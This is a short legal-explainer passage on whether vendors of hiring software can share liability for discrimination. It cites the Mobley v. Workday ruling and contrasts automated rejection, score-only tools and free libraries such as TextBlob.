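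A vendor may also be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue Workday, which sells hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used its software. The applicant had alleged that employers delegated to the software their traditional role of rejecting or advancing candidates. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge decided only that the claim could proceed.

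This theory applies more readily to a company that automatically rejects candidates on an employer's behalf than to one that supplies a score and lets the employer set the cut-off. It would apply even less to the developer of a free library such as TextBlob, who doesn't screen anyone for an employer. An employer that builds its own interview scorer from TextBlob will therefore probably have no vendor to share the liability.
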